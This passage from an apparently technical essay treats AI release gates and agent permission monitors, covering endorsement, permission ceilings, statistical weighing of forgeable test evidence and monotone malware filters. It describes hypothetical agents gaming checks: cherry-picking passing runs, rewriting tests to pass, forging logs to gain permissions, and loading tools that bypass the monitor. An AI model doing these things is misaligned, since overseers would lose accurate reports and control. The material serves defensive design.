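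Endorsements also need a limited scope. In *PerMIT*, each endorsement applies to one exact value and one exact tool, and does not carry over even to a similar tool. An approver's signature should likewise apply only to one build and one step, such as release to a small group of users. Otherwise the product team could use a signature for a modest trial to justify a full launch. Narrow endorsements still leave a gap, because *PerMIT* deliberately does not check how an agent combines or orders separately endorsed values.

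The endorser also has to be outside the agent. Muruaga points out that a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt to ask before acting, so the instruction is not the same as an approval step that separate software enforces.

### Keeping the attacker out of the endorsement

A sound check can still mislead a gate if an attacker decides when it runs. The theory on this began with secrecy. *Declassification* is the deliberate release of secret data, and in 2001 Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced *robust declassification* as a condition for doing it safely. Declassification is robust if attackers control neither whether data is released nor which data is released. In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic illustrate this with a program that publishes a secret if a switch is on. An attacker could release the secret by controlling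 the switch, or change what is released by copying another secret into the same place.

An attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches, so an auditor can judge what the program releases as if nobody were attacking it.

Endorsement can't be quite that strict, because it exists to let some untrusted input through. Myers and colleagues let the attacker choose the endorsed value, assuming that the program's real security policy doesn't depend on it, but they don't let the attacker choose whether the endorsement happens. In their example, a switch the attacker controls determines whether the program endorses the attacker's value, and the endorsed value then determines whether the program releases a secret. Their rule rejects this program because it forbids endorsement in any branch that untrusted data controls.

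For a release gate, this rules out letting the agent choose which of its runs the grader sees. Suppose the update has a flaw that appears in 90% of test runs, and one clean run is enough for a pass. If the operators pick a single run, the update has a 10% chance of passing. If the agent makes twenty independent runs and submits the best, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In both cases, the run is genuine and the grader reports on it honestly, so the operators must choose the runs or receive all of them.

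*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) is a formal model of programs that call language models. It lets a program carry out an endorsement that untrusted data triggered, but at run time the result keeps its untrusted label. A company could similarly use the agent's chosen run for debugging but not count it towards release.

Cecchetti and colleagues found that someone can also abuse an honest endorser by submitting information they could not have read. Suppose Alice bids 100 in a sealed auction, and the auctioneer labels both bids so secret that neither bidder can read them alone. Bob never sees Alice's bid, but he can tell the system to set his own to "Alice's bid plus one". The system allows this because it only moves secret data to an equally secret place. The auctioneer then endorses 101 as Bob's own choice, and Bob wins by one.

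The remedy is *transparent endorsement*, the integrity counterpart of robust declassification. The endorser accepts data only if everyone who could have written it may also read everything that went into it (W ⊆ R, where W is the set of possible writers and R the set of permitted readers). Bob's bid fails because he wrote it but may not read Alice's. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, point out that the extra secrecy made the auction less secure. If the labels let only Alice read her bid and only Bob read his, copying her bid into his would break the ordinary secrecy rules.

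A test environment can have the same fault. Suppose it loads the expected answers into the process that runs the agent's code. Even if the agent never sees them, its code can copy them into the output, and the grader then reports a pass. SplitBench's separate grader prevents this.

### A ceiling that evidence cannot raise

Endorsing every increase separately would be slow for an agent that learns new skills and moves between tasks all day. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, July 2026) proposes a faster arrangement, in which a user sets an upper limit on the agent's permissions in advance and the agent can then earn permissions within that limit. This proposal is separate from the label-checking gate of Zhang, Zheng and Yang.

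The concern is that an agent can change after somebody authorises it. A coding agent with permission to diagnose a test failure might later save untrusted text as a rule for itself, replace its local test program with one that uses the network, or hand the release to a helper agent. A broad permission still applies to the changed agent, while a narrow one eventually blocks useful work or brings back constant requests for approval.

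In this model, the user's grant sets three things. The *ceiling* B is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under the grant, such as changing certain files or contacting a certain server. The initial authority P₀ is a subset of B. The *transition envelope* lists the kinds of change that leave the grant valid. It might include a revised plan but not a new tool.

At each time t, the agent's software proposes some authority P_prop, and a monitor outside the agent's control sets the active authority to

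P_t = P_prop ∩ B

Lowering authority requires no evidence. Any other change, including swapping one permission for another, requires the evidence specified in the grant. Nothing that happens during the session can change the ceiling B, and raising it requires a new grant from the user.

Suppose a developer asks the coding agent to fix a bug, with B = {read, test, edit, push}. "Push" means sending the fix to a branch for human review, and B does not include deploying to users. Test logs count as evidence under the grant, whose envelope does not cover new tools.

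| Event | Proposed authority | Active authority |
|---|---|---|
| Work begins | read, test | read, test |
| A failing test reproduces the bug | read, test, edit | read, test, edit |
| All tests pass after the fix | read, test, edit, push, deploy | read, test, edit, push |
| The agent has finished editing | read, test, push | read, test, push |
| The agent loads a test tool that uses the network | read, test, push | None, because the monitor suspends the grant |

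The monitor removes "deploy" from the third proposal no matter how good the test results are. In the last row, the requested authority is still within B, but the agent is no longer the one the developer authorised.

### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take its effects outside the ceilings that users have issued. For an action a in state S, let Req(a) be the effects that the monitor has verified as the content of the request, and let Eff(S, a) be the effects that the action really has. The theorem has four assumptions:

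1. Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor.
2. The real effects never go beyond the verified request: Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a).
3. All active authority lies within a ceiling that a user issued, including any authority the agent passes to helpers.
4. The agent cannot control the monitor.

The proof is one line. If the monitor admits action a_t under a grant with ceiling B, then

Eff(S_t, a_t) ⊆ Req(a_t) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

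The first inclusion follows from the second assumption. The monitor checks the second inclusion before it admits the action, and the intersection with B guarantees the third inclusion. Protected effects cannot arise any other way, so each one lies within a ceiling. To satisfy the third assumption for helpers, a system can do what Muruaga's does and intersect each helper's permissions with those of the agent that called it, so that authority cannot grow along the chain.

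The second assumption is the easiest to break. Suppose the agent's software loads the networked test tool without updating the monitor. When the agent asks to run the tests, the monitor classifies the request as a permitted local action, and the tool sends the results to an outside server. The monitor has applied its rule correctly, but to outdated information about the agent, so it allows a forbidden transmission every time the agent runs the tests.

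The theorem also covers each effect separately, but not their combined result. An agent allowed to read passwords and send diagnostic messages can leak the passwords without exceeding any ceiling. Preventing this also requires labels on the data. Zhang and Zhang do not offer a general method for choosing B. The guarantee means little if B is too high, and a B that is too low interrupts useful work. Zhang and Zhang have not measured how often either happens.

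### What self-produced evidence can and cannot do

The developer's grant let the agent earn "edit" and "push" with test logs. Against an agent that wants more authority, this requirement adds no protection beyond the ceiling, because the agent can produce the logs itself. It can already read and test, so it can log a failing test to earn "edit". It can then rewrite the tests so that they pass, and earn "push". These two steps take it from P₀ to all of B, so the developer's only guarantee from the start was that the agent's permissions would stay within B.

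Zhang and Zhang generalize this argument. Their method starts with the agent's initial authority, adds any authority for which the agent could produce evidence using what it already has, and repeats until nothing more can be added. The result is a safe upper bound on the authority the agent can gain. If this bound reaches B, the evidence rule has not tightened the guarantee.

The bound is lower than the ceiling B only if some step needs a premise that the agent cannot bring about. For example, if "push" required the approver's countersignature, the agent could earn "edit" but would have to wait for the signature before it could earn "push". An evaluator outside the agent's control could serve the same purpose. This requirement is the clearest mathematical support for the view that trust may rise only through someone who cannot gain from the decision.

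Evidence from the agent is still useful for judging reliability, because most agents most of the time are not trying to deceive anyone, and a failed test is a good reason to withhold a permission from an honest but error-prone agent. The evidence rule can be weak because even an agent that forges everything can raise its authority only to B, which the user had already accepted. Zhang and Zhang also recommend taking back permissions the agent has stopped using, because otherwise its authority gradually rises to B and stays there. This reduces the harm from accidents but not the maximum harm a hostile agent could do, since it can regain the permissions the same way it first got them.

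The same reasoning applies to schemes in which an agent gains autonomy through good performance, such as the ladder in *Soei*. If an agent can reach the top level on its own record alone, the scheme guarantees only the limits that apply at the top level, whichever level the agent is on today.

A release gate can use a ceiling too. Suppose the coding agent has 200,000 users, and before testing begins the approver fixes a list of 10,000 accounts that may receive the update. The product team starts with 2,000 of them and may add more from the list as good usage reports arrive. Honest reports will probably expose a bad update while only 2,000 accounts have it. Even if the team or the agent forges the reports, the update can reach at most 10,000 accounts. The ceiling has to be a fixed list rather than a cap of 5%, because a team that could choose a different 5% each day would reach every user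 in twenty days.

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the user sets the ceiling, which makes sense when the user also bears the risk. At a release gate, the product team asks for authority and gains from a high ceiling. The company therefore must have someone outside G choose B, or the team could set the ceiling at 200,000.

### Does the attack just move to the endorser?

Endorsement removes the one-directional rule's guarantee that a forger can never turn "block" into "allow". An attacker can now target the grader, the analyst or the approver, and if any of them wrongly raises a label, a dangerous update may get through. The value of endorsement depends on how much easier these targets are to defend than the original one.

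Kanniwadi and Myers have a precise answer for programs that follow the labelling rules. They compare a real attacker, who can change any untrusted data at any time, with an imaginary weaker one, who can act only at the points where the program endorses or declassifies something. Their theorem has the form

∀A_r ∃A_i : ⟦p | A_r⟧ ≈ ⟦p | A_i⟧

For every real attack A_r on a program p, the weaker attacker has an attack A_i that is equivalent in what the program does and what the attacker learns. Because the extra powers give the real attacker no advantage, an auditor can concentrate on the endorsement and declassification points, which the code marks explicitly. The researchers checked the proof by computer.

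The theorem doesn't apply directly to a company's release process, because the process is not a program in their small language and a language model inside it follows no labelling rules. But the theorem does support the design. With marked endorsement points, the company in the running example has to examine only three procedures, rather than every route by which a false claim could influence the decision. It can test each procedure by submitting forged evidence.

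A small group of endorsers can still judge badly. The testers in Anthropic's study, who were endorsers of a kind, missed most of the dangerous commands among routine requests. Metere proposes checking each skill once, before the agent starts work, and assigning it one of four levels. An *unverified* skill needs human approval for every irreversible action. An authorised signer has examined the contents of a *declared* skill and vouches that its effects stay within a stated list, so the system asks a human only about irreversible actions outside that list. A *tested* skill has also passed a trial against simulated attackers. A *formal* skill would have a machine-checked proof, which Metere regards as an aspiration for now.

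Each signer may vouch only up to a certain level, and the system never raises a level during a session. Metere prefers fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent could gradually argue its score higher. For the coding agent, the approver would make one careful decision about the update and its maximum level instead of hundreds of small ones. That should reduce the approver's fatigue, although Metere has not measured by how much.

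A well-designed endorsement also preserves part of the old guarantee. If the analyst's finding depends only on whether a crash occurs in a clean environment, a forger can waste the analyst's time but cannot choose the result. Delay therefore remains the forger's best option. A forger who knows how the company handles complaints will report many different crashes instead of sending thirty-eight copies of one complaint. If the forger invents forty crashes and the analyst can investigate ten a day, the update waits four days.

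## Weigh all the evidence, discounted for the chance of forgery

The third view is that a gate should count all the evidence, but discount it for the chance of forgery. A one-directional gate ignores the coding agent's test log whenever it shows a pass, and a gate that relies on endorsement ignores the log until someone with nothing to gain has repeated the tests. If the log is genuine, both gates discard useful evidence.

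### Why a gate should not throw evidence away

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never leaves a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Suppose a gate must choose an action A, such as allowing or blocking, and a report e arrives first. If U(A | e) is the expected value of the action given the report, then

Σₑ P(e) max_A U(A | e) ≥ max_A Σₑ P(e) U(A | e)

The left side is the value of choosing after reading the report, and the right side is the value of choosing beforehand. The left side cannot be smaller, because a gate that has read the report can still make the choice it would have made without reading it. The left side is larger whenever some possible report would change the decision for the better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

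The proof applies even to reports that could be forged, as long as the gate has the rates at which safe and unsafe updates produce each report, including forged ones. But the proof also assumes that using the report changes nothing else, such as how often the agent forges one.

### The price of a possible forgery

Suppose a check flags a safe update with probability a and misses an unsafe one with probability b. Suppose also that an unsafe update has a forged pass with probability s, whatever the check would have found.

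A safe update passes with probability 1 − a. An unsafe one can pass through forgery, with probability s, or without forgery because the check misses the fault, with probability (1 − s)b. A pass therefore favours "safe" by

(1 − a) / (s + (1 − s)b)

An unsafe update sets off an alarm only if nobody forges a pass and the check finds the fault, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − b). A safe update sets one off with probability a, so an alarm favours "unsafe" by

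(1 − s)(1 − b) / a

The gate uses these *likelihood ratios* to weigh the evidence. It starts with the odds that an update is safe, multiplies them by the first ratio after a pass, and divides them by the second after an alarm.

Suppose a check raises an alarm on 5% of safe cases (a = 0.05) and passes 10% of unsafe ones (b = 0.10). Without forgery, a pass favours "safe" by a likelihood ratio of 9.5, and an alarm favours "unsafe" by 18. If forgery turns half of the alarms on unsafe cases into passes (s = 0.5), the ratio for a pass falls by more than four-fifths, to about 1.7, while the ratio for an alarm falls by only half, to 9.

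Even a pass worth 1.7 can change a decision. Suppose that 90 of every 100 updates are safe, and that a false pass does the company ten times as much harm as a false block. The company should release an update only if the odds of safety are better than 10 to 1. Before any test the odds are 9 to 1, so it blocks everything, including the 90 safe updates. If it instead releases whatever passes an unforged test, one unsafe update gets out and 4.5 safe ones stay blocked, which does as much harm as 14.5 false blocks. With s = 0.5, 5.5 unsafe updates get out and the harm rises to 59.5, still a third less than blocking everything. The test stops being useful to this company only when s exceeds about 0.84. If the test log were the only signal, the company would lose that benefit with a strict one-directional gate.

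The formula also helps in deciding whether to spend money on a better test or on preventing forgery. A pass can never favour "safe" by a ratio of more than 1/s, where s is the risk of forgery, so even a perfect test with a 5% risk of forgery has a ratio of at most 20. At s = 0.5, halving s raises the ratio from 1.73 to 2.9, while halving the miss rate b raises it only to 1.81.

### The forgery that the one-directional rule assumes

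So far, only unsafe updates have come with forged reports. Now suppose a rival who wants to delay the company forges an alarm against each safe update with probability f. A safe update then gets an alarm with probability f + (1 − f)a, which replaces a in the ratio for an alarm. It passes with probability (1 − f)(1 − a), which replaces 1 − a in the ratio for a pass.

| Forgery | A pass favours "safe" by | An alarm favours "unsafe" by |
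|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 18 |
| Passes forged for half of unsafe updates (s = 0.5) | 1.7 | 9 |
| Alarms forged for half of safe updates (f = 0.5) | 4.75 | 1.7 |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With f = 0.5 and s = 0, the alarm is a weaker signal than the pass, so a gate that blocked on every alarm and ignored every pass would be relying on the wrong report.

The one-directional rule, which ignores passes and obeys alarms, is a limiting case of these formulas. It assumes that forgers try to produce passes and never alarms, so s is close to 1 and f is 0, and that honest false alarms are very rare. With s = 0.9 and a = 0.001, the formulas nearly reproduce the rule, since a pass favours "safe" by a factor of only 1.1 while an alarm favours "unsafe" by a factor of 90.

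The condition on false alarms matters because the check reports only a pass or an alarm, so if safe and unsafe updates pass equally often, they also set off alarms equally often, and neither result is informative. With *a* set back to 0.05, this happens when *s* reaches 0.94. At *s* = 1, every unsafe update shows a pass, so any alarm must come from a safe one, and a gate that blocks on this check's alarms blocks only safe updates.

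In the last row of the table, the reports have become slightly misleading. They carry no information at all once s and f both reach about 0.46. Engineers who study networks of sensors have a similar result. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2014), sensors send yes-or-no reports to a central combiner, and an attacker controls a fraction α of them. A compromised sensor changes "no" to "yes" with probability P₁₀ and "yes" to "no" with probability P₀₁. The combiner learns nothing once

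α = 1 / (P₁₀ + P₀₁)

An attacker who always changes reports in both directions must control half of the sensors to make their reports uninformative, while one who changes them in only one direction must control all of them. The gate's evidence becomes uninformative at a forgery rate slightly below one half because its forgers know which updates are unsafe, while a compromised sensor can only reverse its own imperfect reading.

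### Huber's capped test

Statisticians met this problem long before anyone built a safety gate. The standard way to decide between two hypotheses is to multiply the likelihood ratios of all the observations. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single ratio of zero or infinity then settles the result, even if that observation is a recording error. His remedy is to cap each ratio before multiplying:

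π(x) = max(c′, min(c″, p₁(x)/p₀(x)))

Here p₀(x) and p₁(x) are the probabilities of observation x for a safe and an unsafe update, and c′ and c″ are the lower and upper caps. The caps come from an assumed contamination rate ε, meaning that each observation follows the ideal model with probability 1 − ε and could be anything with probability ε. Huber proved that no other test does better against the worst contamination of this kind.

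For a check that reports only "pass" or "alarm", the worst contamination is always the misleading report. The formulas for s and f are therefore Huber's test with a separate contamination rate for each hypothesis. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) sets out this version. If only unsafe updates come with forged reports, the test limits how strongly a pass can favour "safe" but not how strongly an alarm can favour "unsafe". With s = 0.5, a pass can never favour "safe" by more than a factor of 2, while an alarm that would be a million times more likely from an unsafe update without forgery still favours "unsafe" by a factor of half a million. If f is 0.5 instead, no alarm can favour "unsafe" by more than a factor of 2.

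Huber wanted to prevent a few bad observations from overriding the majority, but he added that a dissenting minority may be the best source of information for improving the model. For the update that leaks passwords, the evaluation server is that minority, with one alarm against three passes. If the company assumed that s and f were 0.2 for all four sources, the server's alarm would divide the odds of safety by 3, and each pass would multiply them by 2.7. The odds would then be 9 × 2.7³ / 3, or about 60 to 1, and the gate would release the update.

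The rates therefore have to differ by source. If s and f are 0.01 for the server, its alarm divides the odds that the update is safe by 15. The log's pass, at s = 0.5, multiplies them by 1.7, and the reviewer and approver add nothing because both relied on the log. The odds are about even, far below the required 10 to 1, so the gate blocks the update.

A company can also repeat a test until the evidence is strong enough. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, modified Huber's test so that its user can limit one error rate in advance. If the company wants to release at most 1% of unsafe updates, it starts a score at 1, multiplies it by the pass's ratio after each pass, divides it by the alarm's ratio after each alarm, and releases the update if the score reaches 1/0.01 = 100. The 1% limit holds however often the company checks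 the score. Without forgery, three passes in a row are enough to reach 100, but at s = 0.5 it takes nine.

Their guarantee also covers a forger who watches earlier results and changes methods in response, as long as the chance of forgery on every run stays within the assumed limit. Someone who can write to the whole log is not bound by that limit, because they can forge all nine passes as easily as one.

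Collective forgery of this kind puts a low ceiling on what agreement can prove. If a forger fakes all n reports together with probability s, unanimous passes favour "safe" by

(1 − a)ⁿ / (s + (1 − s)bⁿ)

If s is only 0.01, four passes are worth about 81, compared with more than 8,000 if nobody can forge them. A fifth pass lowers the figure to 77, because honest checks would probably have raised a false alarm by then. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same effect in archaeological and legal evidence. It also found that some analyses of the tests cryptographers use to identify prime numbers underestimate the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰, because they leave out the chance that the test itself has failed.

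A test designed to withstand a rival's false alarms needs more runs to clear a safe update, even if there is no rival. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) presents a test that removes this delay in the long run, for reports that can take only a limited number of values. The test uses earlier reports to estimate how the update behaves, and recalculates its caps before each new report. It eventually gathers evidence as fast as a test designed with that behavior known from the start. The company would still have to state in advance how far forgery can distort the reports on an unsafe update.

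### Why some checks should be vetoes

The main objection to weighing, as with averages, is that a high score on one item can make up for a failure on another. Zabolotnii gives an example from the documentation of the software vendor whose weights he tested. A message that has an 85% chance of being a request for someone's password scores 0.85 × 0.45 = 0.38. Unless the message also looks suspicious in other ways, it stays below the thresholds for both quarantine and human review. He notes that in research on consumer choice, such trade-offs describe what people prefer. When the items are safety conditions, the same trade-offs allow meeting one condition to excuse failing another.

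He therefore lets some checks veto an action whenever they fail or give no answer. He still uses scores to route cases, for instance to a human reviewer, but not to authorise actions. A veto also leaves a clearer record because it identifies the failed condition, whereas a total score does not show which signal caused the block.

The objection can also apply to likelihood ratios. Taking logarithms turns their product into a sum, so weighing is a weighted score whose weights come from error rates. In the password example, after the server's alarm, the other signals need a combined ratio of about 17 to reach odds of 10 to 1. The log's ratio is too small for that, but two further independent checks worth 9.5 each would be enough, and the server would lose its effective veto.

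Whether the new checks should override the server's alarm depends on what they test. If both look for the same password leak and find nothing, the alarm may well be false, and a gate that can never reconsider it will hold back a harmless update. If they test something else, such as whether the agent deletes files by mistake, their passes have no bearing on the leak. The gate goes wrong only if it treats "safe" as a single property that every test measures.

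The gate should weigh the evidence for each hazard separately and approve an update only if every hazard clears its own threshold. Suppose the evidence gives a 99.9% chance that the update does not delete files, a 99.9% chance that it does not run forbidden commands, and a 50% chance that it does not leak passwords. The average is 83%, but the chance that the update has none of the three faults cannot exceed 50%, the lowest of the figures. Separate thresholds still let the gate weigh all the evidence about each hazard, but they prevent a low risk of one hazard from offsetting a high risk of another.

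The weighing view still differs from a one-directional gate on forgeable alarms. The gate gives any anonymous complaint an absolute veto. On the weighing view, an alarm can favour "unsafe" by a factor of at most 1/f, so only an alarm that can't be forged and is never wrong deserves such a veto.

### Two systems that treat good and bad news differently

Working systems mix scores and one-way rules. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that gives each AI agent a risk score from 0 to 100. An agent starts with 5 points. It gains 4 for every tool that can change data, 30 if no human oversees it, and up to 60 for handling sensitive data. Fairness audits and red-team tests (simulated attacks) can subtract points. An agent that scores 85 or more needs explicit approval.

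Other parts of KYA can only make its assessment stricter. The software multiplies the score for certain dangerous combinations and rejects any multiplier below 1. For example, one test agent ran code and also accepted text from users, so a multiplier of 1.5 raised its score from 63 to 94. Customers may make the default weights stricter but not looser.

A forger could exploit the subtraction for audits. If a clean red-team report were worth 10 points, that agent would score (63 − 10) × 1.5, or about 80, and would no longer need explicit approval. The formula halves the weight of an audit after 180 days but does not discount it for the chance of forgery. Quadri drew the weights from published guidance, internal red-team tests and expert judgement, and does not claim that they are optimal.

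KYA's score also adds factors that affect how much harm a fault would do, such as access to medical records, to evidence of how likely a fault is, such as an audit. A good audit can therefore offset high stakes. A gate should keep the two separate, as in the example of 100 updates, where the harm sets the threshold of 10 to 1 and the evidence changes the odds.

*AECG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a system for managing the memory of teams of AI agents, has the opposite bias from a one-directional gate. It stores *skills*, reusable procedures that the agents have drawn from earlier tasks, and keeps a running estimate of each one's reliability. A successful task counts in favour of the skills the agents used, weighted by confidence. A failed task counts against a skill only if two AI judges, working separately, both attribute the failure to that skill at the same level of the team's work,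 with an average confidence of at least 0.70. If either judge abstains or they disagree, the failure changes no estimate.

A task can fail for many reasons unrelated to a particular skill, so *a*, in the terms used for the gate, is high. If tasks fail 50% of the time with a sound skill and 90% of the time with a bad one, a failure favours "bad" by a factor of only 1.8, while a success favours "sound" by a factor of 5. Counting a failure only when the judges can attribute it to the skill makes evidence against the skill rarer but more informative.

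AECG achieved the best score in 11 of 12 combinations of benchmark and agent framework. Tian and colleagues tested the effect of removing each of three other parts of the system, but not the rule for admitting failures, so that rule's contribution is unknown. The rule suits a setting where the main danger is blaming a useful skill by mistake. At a release gate it would help a forger, who could produce any number of successes and would only have to confuse one judge to keep a failure from being admitted. AECG itself uses vetoes for the decision most like a release. A revised skill returns to service only if it corrects every recorded failure in a replay and its success rate on old tasks falls by no more than five percentage points.

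### Estimating forgery by an opponent who adapts

Weighing the evidence requires a value for s, and a company rarely has a good one. The best rule for combining sensor reports likewise depends on each sensor's error rates, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes as rarely available. One substitute for known error rates is to drop sensors that disagree too often with the final decision. This can work for sensors that report thousands of times. But a company releases only a few updates a year, and a patient forger can report honestly until an important update.

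Past data cannot settle the question either. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) note in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* that nobody can estimate the contamination rate from the observations alone if the contamination may take any form. A successful forgery looks like a genuine pass, so METR's count of spoofed OpenAI transcripts, for example, covers only those the investigators could recognise.

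Chen and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't require knowing the rate of forgery. Applied to the gate, it would check whether the share of passes over many runs is closer to the 95% expected from a safe update or the 10% expected from an unsafe one, with the dividing line at 52.5%. With ε at 0.2, 50 runs keep the sum of the two worst-case error rates below about 2.6%. But this guarantee holds only while ε is below 0.425, half the difference between 95% and 10%, so the company still needs a limit on the rate of forgery before it can trust the result. At s = 0.5, for example, an unsafe update passes 55% of its runs, and the test classifies it as safe.

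The rate can also change because the gate starts using the signal. Suppose the company studies its test logs while they have no influence on releases, and correctly finds that s = 0.1. A pass then multiplies the odds by 5, to 45 to 1, so the company decides to release based on the log alone. It expects a cost of 23.5 per 100 updates instead of 90. But the forger now has a reason to forge the log, so s rises to 0.95 and the actual cost is 100, which is more than if the company had ignored the log. This does not contradict Good's theorem, which assumes that using the evidence leaves the forger's behaviour unchanged.

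A company may know s only as a range. Bradley and Steele show in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also fails for plausible ways of making decisions with such imprecise probabilities. Suppose s could be anything from 0 to 1, the company always assumes the worst value for the report in front of it, and a false pass is now 8.8 times as bad as a false block. With no test, the odds of 9 to 1 are good enough to release. After a pass, the worst case is s = 1, which multiplies the odds by 0.95 to give 8.55, so the company blocks. After an alarm, the worst case is s = 0, and it blocks again. Because running the free test guarantees a block, the company would rather not run it.

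The same worst-case reasoning also supports the one-directional rule. When s could be anything, a cautious gate counts a pass for almost nothing and an alarm for its full 18. The rule is therefore reasonable when we know nothing about how often unsafe updates come with forged passes, provided that nobody forges alarms.

Better protection narrows the range. If the evaluation server's design justifies a limit of 0.02 on s, a pass from it multiplies the odds by at least 8 even in the worst case, raising them from 9:1 to more than 70:1. An integrity label can supply such a limit without any record of past forgeries. The agent can rewrite the test log at will, so no limit below 1 is safe for the log against a determined forger.

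A company can also limit the harm a wrong estimate could do. MohammadpourAzari, Zarei and Fazli (2026), in *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions*, tried this with stock forecasts. They used 24 stocks to decide whether to follow the forecasts or bet against them, then tested that choice on 82 others. Neither that choice nor its opposite beat holding all the stocks equally. But their system limited how much money the forecasts could move, and in a later run on the same 82 stocks, its portfolio stayed within 0.16% of one that ignored the forecasts. A release gate could likewise use the weighed evidence only to decide how many of the 10,000 accounts allowed by the approver's ceiling receive the update.

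## Should a gate ignore what the judged party says in its own favour?

When the coding agent reports that its tests passed, a one-directional gate ignores the report, while a gate that weighs all the evidence counts it slightly in the agent's favour. Designers of two widely used kinds of software, malware filters and Claude Code's auto mode, have faced the same choice. Malware filters check files whose authors want them to look harmless, and auto mode checks commands from a language model that can argue for them. Both groups of designers chose to ignore much of the favourable evidence, and there are measurements of the benefits and drawbacks.

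### How harmless content misled malware filters

Malware is deliberately harmful software, and a malware filter is a gate that decides whether a file may run. Early filters compared each file with a list of known malware, so they missed new malware. Learned filters extract *features* from the file, such as the system functions it calls or the permissions it requests. They use past examples to estimate how strongly each feature indicates malware or harmless software.

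The simplest learned filter adds up a weight for each feature it finds in a file. Suppose it blocks any file that scores 4 or more. Encrypting many files adds 3, deleting backups adds 3, and each feature typical of ordinary programs, such as a help menu, subtracts 1. Ransomware that does both scores 6. If its author adds a help menu and two other ordinary features, the score drops to 3 and the filter lets it run, although it does just as much damage. Adding features is easy because a file can contain code that never runs, but removing the encryption would defeat the author's purpose.

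Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, trace this weakness to spam filters. Lowd and Meek showed more than twenty years ago that spammers could get past a filter by adding words common in legitimate email. *More Is Never Less* also cites an attack on a filter for PDFs, in which added content cut the typical score of a malicious file from nearly 100% to about 33%.

In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber reported the same problem in Cylance's commercial antivirus product, which used a neural network to classify files. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the researchers got about 85% of the malicious files they tested past the product by adding content to them, while Cylance put the figure at 50% in its own tests. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the bypass was not universal because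 it affected one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

Cylance fixed the product within days. It added checks for tampering, made the model detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center thought attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features. It saw the flaw as an example of a common weakness in machine learning and did not expect an easy solution.

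### Features that can only raise suspicion

A more thorough remedy had appeared the year before. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed a filter that added content could never sway. Describe each file by a list x, with 1 for every feature it has and 0 for every feature it lacks, and let f(x) be 1 if the filter calls the file malware and 0 if not. The filter is *monotone* if

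x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that the second file has every feature of the first and perhaps some more. If the filter blocks a file, it therefore blocks every file that someone could make by adding features to it. This is the one-directional rule, applied to the features of a file instead of the reports that reach a gate.

The guarantee is useful only if attackers can't remove the features that count against them. Incer and colleagues therefore went through 13 categories of features from an earlier filter and asked in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. A malware author can easily import extra system functions, but may break the malware by removing one it uses. The researchers kept such features and dropped those that an attacker could change at will in either direction, such as the internet addresses a program contacts. Eight of the 13 categories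 remained, at least in part.

One of the eight contains favourable evidence. A software publisher can sign a program with a secret key, and a signature from a well-known company is good evidence that the program is harmless. Anybody can strip a signature from a file, but a malware author can hardly get one from a company like Dell. Incer and colleagues therefore coded this evidence in reverse, so that *lacking* a given company's signature counts as a suspicious feature. They accepted only signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their training data, and checked the list by hand. In the terms used for release gates, their filter uses the integrity label to decide which favourable evidence to count, ignoring what the file's author could have produced and counting what comes from somebody else.

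Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, reached the same property by a simpler route, which is to forbid negative weights. Their filter blocks a file when

w · x ≥ |b|

where w is the list of weights, all of them zero or more, and |b| is the threshold. In the ransomware example, the help menu's weight would rise from −1 to 0, and the score would stay at 6 no matter what the author added. The filter still learns from harmless files, but uses them only to decide how much suspicious evidence is enough to block.

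Both methods assume that nobody wants to make a harmless file look malicious. That assumption is safer for a malware filter than for a release gate, because a rival usually can't add features to someone else's program but can easily file a false complaint.

### What the constraint costs

Suppose a legitimate backup program also encrypts many files and deletes old backups. With four ordinary features, it scores 6 − 4 = 2 on the original filter and runs. On the monotone filter it scores 6, the same as the ransomware. Raising the threshold to 7 would spare the backup program but also let the ransomware through. At the same rate of false blocks, a monotone filter tends to miss more malware than one that subtracts points for ordinary features.

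Incer and colleagues measured this on 1.1 million programs collected between 2011 and 2014. They trained each filter on older scans and tested it on the next 40,000, repeating this for five dates. At a false-block rate of about 1%, the ordinary filter caught 74.6% of the malware and the monotone one caught 61.9%. Part of this difference of about 13 percentage points comes from the dropped features and part from the monotone rule, but the comparison does not separate the two.

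Fleshman and colleagues tested two malware filters and two collections of email. Their attacker knew everything about the filter but could only add content.

| Filter | Accuracy without an attack: ordinary / non-negative | Share of malicious items that got through under attack: ordinary / non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes | 94.1% / 89.4% | 95.4% / 0.6% |
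| Filter based on short byte sequences | 95.5% / 91.1% | 100% / 0% |
| Spam, 2006 collection | 96.5% / 82.6% | 100% / 0% |
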